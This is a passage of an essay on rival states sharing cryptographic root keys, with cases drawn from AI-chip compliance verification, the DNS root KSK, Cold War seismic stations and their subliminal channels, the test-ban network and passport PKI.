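This approach suits keys that governments could hold jointly. Each government could divide its own share of a firmware-signing key between chips from several countries, so that a flaw in one make of HSM would not expose the share. IANA could do the same with the root KSK, which currently depends on one random number generator.

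The approach is less helpful for a key inside an AI chip. A server could carry two small security chips from rival countries, which would sign each report together. Neither country could forge a signature by extracting the key from its own chip. But both security chips would depend on the AI chip for information about what it was running, and they would sign the report even if that information was false.

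### What rival states would need

In Baker and colleagues' terms, the Prover is the country that must show it is following an agreement, and the Verifier is the country that checks. Any device they both rely on has to address the Prover's fear that it will spy on or sabotage the Prover's AI models, as well as the Verifier's fear that the Prover has tampered with it.

For monitoring devices, Baker and colleagues recommend a single design for all parties that is as simple as possible, open source, vetted by each side and perhaps developed jointly. The Prover would oversee manufacture, scan the devices it received and take apart a random sample. It would also limit how much data a device could send out. The Verifier would want a supply chain it trusted and tamper-evident enclosures that inspectors would check periodically. The proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees includes similar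 requirements for its enclosure and separate processor.

These conditions are much easier to meet for a small device than for an AI chip. Baker and colleagues doubt that security features inside AI chips will be robust any time soon. The same chip has to run the AI and report on it, so every security improvement has to be weighed against speed and release dates. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw once a chip has left the factory. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and Nvidia has sold many more chips since the 2023 estimate behind that figure. Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, on-chip methods will have permanent flaws that a state could use to bypass them, although they say existing features might be good enough.

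They therefore also consider separate monitoring devices. A simple one, such as a power meter, could use an older manufacturing process with fewer trade secrets and larger features that are easier to photograph. A device that reads the traffic between AI servers would be harder to build this way, because it has to handle around 100 gigabytes a second. It would also capture only the traffic that passed through it, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to tell from this traffic whether a cluster ran only the work its owner declared.

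A public design also helps attackers find weaknesses, and the main international scheme for certifying secure hardware, Common Criteria, rewards companies for keeping their designs confidential. This security objection seems weaker among major powers than in a consumer market, because an intelligence agency may well obtain the design anyway, and would then know about flaws that the other side's experts had no chance to find. The loss of commercial secrets is a stronger objection. A government might accept inspection of a small security chip but refuse it for the AI chip that gives its industry an advantage.

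The most serious difficulty is that a Prover can keep a device for years in its own building, and no laboratory test can show that it will withstand everything a state might try in that time. Baker and colleagues suggest cameras, seals and surprise inspections, which aim to reveal tampering instead of preventing it. This is more realistic, but the Verifier then depends on access that the Prover could withdraw in a crisis.

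One of their proposals largely avoids the need for a chip that both sides trust. The Verifier would bring its own computers to a small, jointly guarded site and rerun random parts of the Prover's declared work on them. The Verifier would run and physically protect the machines, while the Prover would control the surrounding room, search people as they left and limit what information went out. The Verifier could rely on the results because the machines were its own, and the Prover wouldn't need to trust those machines if it could stop them from communicating.

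The site would still need declared work to check, and it couldn't by itself find a data centre that the Prover had hidden. A Prover might also invent records that pass when the Verifier repeats a sample of them. Researchers have proposed defences, such as forcing the Prover to use training data in a random order, but have done only limited testing of them. Baker and colleagues would combine several methods, including some that don't depend on any chip, such as whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work.

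## How governments have treated shared root keys

There is no public record of rival governments making a root secret together. They have had at least three occasions to consider it, and each time they chose another arrangement: when the United States decided who would sign the DNS root, when nuclear powers planned seismic stations on each other's territory, and when states began putting signed data into passports.

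### Who should sign the root

By the spring of 2007, before the DNS root was signed, a US Department of Homeland Security report on DNSSEC had caused an international row. According to Newswise's *Academic Group Releases Plan to Share Power Over Internet Root Zone Keys*, the report raised fears that the US government planned to control the "master keys" to the internet.

On 17 May, Kuerbis and Mueller (2007) of the Internet Governance Project, a group centred at Syracuse University, proposed an alternative in *Securing The Root*. They wanted to spread the authority to sign while avoiding "the risks and pitfalls of an intergovernmental power sharing scheme". According to the project's summary, a small number of non-governmental "Root Key Operators" would generate, use and distribute both the key-signing keys and the zone-signing keys. Governments would hold no keys, and the United States would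 lose its special oversight.

In the paper, the Internet Governance Project argued for this on the grounds that several operators would be more resilient than one and would share the liability. It conceded that a process involving several parties, perhaps at short notice, would have to be well documented, tested and transparent, but thought the burden bearable because the root's trust anchor would rarely change.

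Several operators would not necessarily be safer than one, because a DNSSEC resolver normally accepts an answer if a valid chain of signatures leads to any one of its trust anchors. If five operators each had their own key, and resolvers held all five public keys as trust anchors, one dishonest operator could forge root data alone. The operators could avoid this by sharing a single key under a threshold scheme, but they would then have to act together for every signature.

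Some of the people who ran national domains also worried about a single body controlling the key. At an internet governance meeting in Rio, the chief executive of the largest country-code registry argued that signing the root meant deciding whether to trust one body or several. The Internet Governance Project reports that she and a representative of Brazil's internet steering committee expressed this concern openly.

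The decision belonged to the US government, whose National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, oversaw the root under contracts with ICANN and Verisign. On 9 October 2008 NTIA published a notice of inquiry, *Enhancing the Security and Stability of the Internet's Domain Name* (2008), and took public comments until 24 November. NTIA's *Public Comments Regarding the Deployment of DNSSEC* (2008) lists the supporting papers, which included diagrams of possible arrangements and competing proposals that ICANN and Verisign had submitted that September.

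| Proposal | Who would control the root KSK | Who would sign the root zone |
|---|---|---|
| Kuerbis and Mueller | Several non-governmental operators | The same operators would hold the zone-signing keys |
| Verisign | The organisations that run the root servers, with a minimum number having to take part | Verisign |
| ICANN | ICANN | ICANN |
| NTIA's third diagram | A separate "Root Key Operator" | The root zone maintainer, then Verisign |
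| NTIA's fourth diagram | The IANA operator would do the work, but other organisations might have control | The IANA operator |

Verisign's plan was the closest to a threshold scheme, but it would have been less international than it appeared. It would have shared the key among the twelve organisations that run the root servers. Nine of these are American, including three that are part of the federal government, and the others are Swedish, Dutch and Japanese. With a threshold of nine or fewer, the American organisations could have signed without the other three.

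NTIA's own options also kept the United States in charge. In both *Proposed Process Flow No. 3* and *Proposed Process Flow No. 4*, an "Administrator", the role NTIA played, authorises every change to the root zone and every update to its keys. At least one respondent went much further than any of these plans and wanted each country to make its own decisions about the root, arguing that no organisation has everybody's complete trust.

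The US government adopted none of the plans for sharing the key-signing key (KSK). It gave that key to ICANN, as the IANA operator, and left Verisign with the zone-signing key. A later version of NTIA's *IANA Functions Contract* makes the operator responsible for generating, publishing and using the KSK, in collaboration with NTIA and the root zone maintainer. This does divide power between two signers, but both are American organisations and each makes its own key. The community representatives were the only part of the sharing idea that remained.

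### Citizens of rival states, but not their delegates

ICANN chose the first 21 representatives from volunteers in June 2010. According to IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010), nobody affiliated with ICANN, Verisign or the US Department of Commerce could serve. The present rule no longer mentions the Commerce Department, whose contract with ICANN ended in 2016.

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 current representatives of 17 nationalities, including three Americans. Jiankang Yao, a Chinese citizen, has held one of the seven recovery shares since 2010. Dmitry Burkov, a Russian, was a crypto officer for the California facility from 2010 until 2023, when Ralf Weber, a German, replaced him. None of the 21 representatives or the 12 people in reserve is now Russian. IANA doesn't explain the change, but two other officers left in the same year and most of the original group has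 now retired, so it may have been ordinary turnover.

Yao's share gives China very little power over the root key, so this is not really joint custody by rival powers. He would need four other share holders to use his share and two others to block a recovery, and the encrypted backups are in the United States. His card can leave the country, however. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* says that no general export restrictions are expected, because the card holds only a fragment of a key.

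No government sent the volunteers who take part in ICANN's key ceremonies. ICANN picked them, and no state can officially instruct them or replace them with someone it prefers. That was probably deliberate, and one advantage is that a dispute between two governments does not automatically become a dispute in the ceremony room. But a government that wants assurance from its own officials, using equipment they have examined, gets only the opinion of a respected engineer who is one of its citizens, and whom it or another government could pressure.

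Russia and China nevertheless depend on the shared root key. The root zone contains fingerprints of the keys for .ru and .cn, which IANA and Verisign sign along with those of other top-level domains. A 2019 Russian law provides for a national domain name system intended to keep working if the country is cut off from the global one.

### Two sites in one country

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*, NTIA's contract with ICANN arguably gave the US government more influence over ICANN and the DNS than other governments had. The contract lapsed in 2016, and ICANN made a new one with its own affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers.

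ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) requires the affiliate to be a Californian non-profit, to perform its work in the United States, and to be able to show that "all primary operations and systems" will remain there. It also requires at least two geographically dispersed sites in the country. Separate sites protect against an earthquake in California or a storm in Virginia, but a US court order or a change in immigration policy would affect both.

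George Michaelson, an Australian who became a crypto officer for the Virginia facility in 2024, raised the lack of a site outside the United States when ICANN was reviewing the contract. Writing in a private capacity on 14 April 2025, he praised the staff and said his request did not come from any lack of trust in them (Michaelson, 2025, *A response to "Second IANA Naming Function Review Team (IFR2) Initial Report"*). He objected that the wider community had had to accept, for 15 years, a decision made under different circumstances. When he had asked about it at the time, he was told privately that ICANN had considered a site abroad but had not thought it expedient. He knew of no substantive discussion and no way to start a review.

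He asked for a formal public review and accepted that it might find no need for change. He suggested Geneva or Singapore as a site, since ICANN already has offices there. Replacing one American site would leave the routine as it is, while adding a third would cost more and require reworking the schedule.

His more immediate worry was that visa or immigration problems might keep too many representatives away. ICANN might then come to rely on the smaller quorums and workarounds it used during the pandemic, and people would trust the result less. He made the point about government action explicitly in *Signing the root in public*, published in July 2025 by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry where he works.

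A normal signing needs three of a site's seven officers, and by IANA's list only one of the seven at Culpeper is American and none at El Segundo is. If the United States stopped admitting foreign officers, it could therefore prevent a quorum at either site without persuading any of them to refuse, unless enough of them already live in the country. The DNS would probably carry on, because IANA's disaster rules let management depart from the usual controls, but the people in the room would then be mostly ICANN's own staff. The three-of-seven rule does not take into account that the United States can exclude the outsiders by controlling its border.

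Moving a site abroad would make the root harder to block, but it would also make the key slightly easier to steal. Each working HSM contains the whole root KSK, so a facility in Geneva would put a complete copy within reach of a second government. Threshold signing between sites in different countries would avoid this tradeoff, but Michaelson did not ask for it, and it would be a much bigger change.

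The review team decided that the request was outside its scope. ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2025) said the team would pass it on, and a draft of the final report, ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review* (2025), names the ICANN Board as the recipient. The draft's clause-by-clause review of the contract lists "No findings" for the clause on US presence. The team also complained that it had been hard to find out how ICANN had amended the contract since 2016, so the original wording may have changed.

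ICANN's Board accepted the review's four recommendations on 14 September 2025, none of which concerns location. Josifi (2025), in *IFR2 Recommendations Approval By ICANN Board*, told the team that the Board's approval was the final step before closing the review. ICANN's project page *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)*, updated in 2026, reports that work has started on the recommendations and on "two comments" from the final report. Michaelson's is probably one of them, since the team forwarded only two. The ceremonies have not moved in the meantime. Foley (2025), IANA's cryptographic key manager, scheduled the April 2026 ceremony for Culpeper, and IANA held the August one in El Segundo.

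### Seismic data from a rival's territory

The problem was much more severe in arms control, because each side assumed from the start that the other would cheat. In the late 1970s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and each side would have relied on seismic stations inside the other's borders to check compliance.

Gustavus Simmons, who later wrote with Ingemarsson against "autocratic" secret sharing, worked on these stations at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. His *How to Insure That Data Acquired to Verify Treaty Compliance Are Trustworthy* (1988) describes the problem. The instruments would sit in a sealed package down a borehole, but the data would leave the country over lines that the host controlled. A host that had just tested a bomb could replace that hour's readings with a recording from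 a quiet day.

Encryption would have prevented this, but no government wants a rival's sealed device on its soil sending messages it can't read. The readings therefore had to be sent unencrypted, with proof of their origin attached.

One method uses a secret key shared between the station and the monitoring country. The station calculates a short code from its readings and the key, and attaches the code to the readings. Without the key, the host country can't forge a code, but it can't check one either, so it can't rule out that the code hides a spy's report. The monitoring country could hand over each key after it had gone out of use, and the host could then check the old codes, but any hidden message would already have arrived.

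Public-key signatures solve this part of the problem. The station signs each batch of readings with a private key, and the host gets the public key. Both sides can read everything, and the host checks every signature before releasing the data but cannot forge one.

Simmons then realised that a valid signature can hide a message. In *The History of Subliminal Channels* (1998) he traces this to 1978, when the United States was considering a way for the Soviet Union to count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The scheme needed signed messages, and hidden bits in the signatures could reveal where the missiles were, since ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000.

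The toy Schnorr key that Ana, Ben and Chen made, with private key 6 and public key 18, shows how a dishonest station can hide a message in its signatures. For each signature, the station publishes 2 raised to a fresh random number, modulo 23. To send a 1, it keeps picking numbers until the published value is odd, and to send a 0, until it is even.

| Hidden bit | Random number | Published value | Answer, if the challenge is 3 | Check |
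|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 5 + 3 × 6 = 23, or 1 on the 11-hour clock | 2¹ and 9 × 18³ both leave 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 + 3 × 6 = 19, or 8 on the clock | 2⁸ and 2 × 18³ both leave 3 |

Both signatures are perfectly valid, and the host has no reason to stop either of them.

An accomplice who knows the private key can do far better. From the first signature they calculate 1 − 3 × 6, which is −17, or 5 on the clock, and this gives them the whole random number. The station can hide any message in that number, suitably scrambled. In a real scheme, each signature could carry roughly 250 bits. A station that signed every ten seconds could leak about 270 kilobytes a day, and the country that built the station would probably know its key.

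The obvious defence against hiding data in signatures is a signature type that allows only one valid signature for each message. The common form of RSA that IANA uses for the root works this way. ECDSA, which IANA plans to adopt, does not, because every signature uses a random number. After the change, a rigged HSM could in principle leak the root KSK a little at a time through valid signatures. Even with RSA, a seismic station could hide bits in the noise of its readings, so the host would still want to examine the equipment.

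Public-key signatures also left the problem of convincing third parties. If the United States had made the station's key, it could have forged the record of an explosion, and the Soviet Union could have dismissed a real record as a forgery. Other governments could not have told who was lying. A station that signed every record with two keys, one from each side, would solve both problems, because neither side could produce both signatures alone. The two keys need never be combined, and neither side has to trust the other's random numbers. Simmons's 1988 paper has the same aim of producing data that the host, the monitoring country and outsiders can all trust, even though each suspects the others.

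Nobody found out whether the Soviet Union would have accepted all of this. The negotiations ended in 1980 without a treaty.

### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, adopted the idea of authenticated stations. It has not entered into force because some of the states that must ratify it have not done so. Its preparatory organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide network of stations that monitor the ground, oceans and air for explosions or sample the atmosphere for radioactive traces.

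Each station in the network signs its data with its own key, and the organisation's technical secretariat certifies the matching public keys. The data go to Vienna and from there to the member states, which can analyse them independently. The root is the secretariat's certificate key. Rival states rely on it, but they pay for and oversee the international body that keeps it rather than holding shares of the key themselves.

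This arrangement is easier to accept than a shared key for missiles would be, because cheating with one key gains little. A large underground explosion shakes instruments in many countries, so a state that forged its own station's readings would still have to explain the others. If a dishonest secretariat certified a false key, governments would see the discrepancy in readings from their own seismometers. The readings also cannot be used as a weapon. Russia withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty in 2023 but said it would remain a signatory and keep sending data, so the arrangement has survived at least one serious deterioration in relations.

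### A root for every passport office

Passports show what governments do when the technology doesn't force them to share. An electronic passport contains a chip with the holder's details and photograph, signed by the country that issued it. Border officers everywhere need to check the signature. Under Doc 9303, the standard for travel documents set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, it works as follows:

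1. Each state creates its own root key, called the country signing key.
2. It uses this key to certify the keys of the offices or printers that make its passports.
3. They sign a set of hashes of the data on each passport's chip.
4. At the border, a reader recalculates the hashes, checks the signature, and follows the certificates back to the issuing state's public root key.

The border authority must already have the genuine root key of the issuing state. Governments can exchange these keys through diplomatic channels, but 190 states would need 17,955 pairwise exchanges. ICAO therefore runs a Public Key Directory, where states submit their certificates and download everyone else's, along with lists of revoked certificates. Some states also publish a "master list" of the foreign root keys they have checked, which other states can use if they trust the publisher.

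Each border authority decides which countries' keys it will accept, and ICAO holds no key that can make a French passport valid, so its directory is not a root of trust like the DNS root. Rival states can therefore take part without agreeing on who is in charge. Unlike the DNS root key, which a thief could use to attack every domain, a stolen state root key would let a thief forge only that state's passports.

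Such an arrangement is possible because everybody recognises a passport's issuer as the only one entitled to issue it. It doesn't protect against misuse by the issuer. If a government gives its spy a passport in a false name, the signature is still valid. A joint key wouldn't prevent this, because the other signers couldn't know who the bearer was. A jointly held vendor certificate key would face the same blind-certification problem at a chip factory. States tolerate this problem with passports because they can refuse a traveller entry, demand a visa or expel a diplomat.

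### How much these cases can support

| System | Who holds the root secret | What other states receive |
|---|---|---|
| DNS root | One Californian non-profit, at two American sites | The public key, the public record, and places for some of their citizens |
| Planned seismic stations | A sealed station, and perhaps the country that built it | The public key and readable data |
| Test-ban network | An international secretariat | Signed data from all stations, and a say in running the organisation |
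| Passports | Each state, for its own documents | Every other state's public key |

Governments in these cases cared more about being able to verify with a key than about owning part of it. Where each could have its own root, as with passports, they kept separate roots and exchanged public keys. Where the system needed a single root, one organisation held it and others watched or oversaw. Governments have accepted this arrangement most readily when they could read everything the key signed and had another way to catch a false statement. The DNS root has weaker safeguards against false statements than the test-ban network, which may be one reason its location is still a grievance.

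This is a loosely supported tendency. If rivals agreed to a joint root in half of all suitable cases, three such cases would still all lack one about one time in eight. The three cases also come only from those that became public, and two intelligence services that shared a key would have no reason to announce it.

These cases contain hardly any refusals, so they don't show that rival states have considered a jointly generated root and rejected it. The seismic talks ended before anyone had to decide, and passport offices had no need for a common key. In 2008 one government decided for everyone else, and the best-developed proposal for sharing deliberately excluded governments.

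Missing technology partly explains why governments did not generate these keys jointly. Pedersen published his protocol for distributed key generation in 1991, more than ten years after the seismic negotiations. This explanation is weaker for the DNS, because cryptographers had worked out threshold RSA without a trusted dealer years before the 2008 consultation, and Verisign's plan would have required several organisations to act together. The US government had a workable alternative but preferred one operator with invited witnesses.
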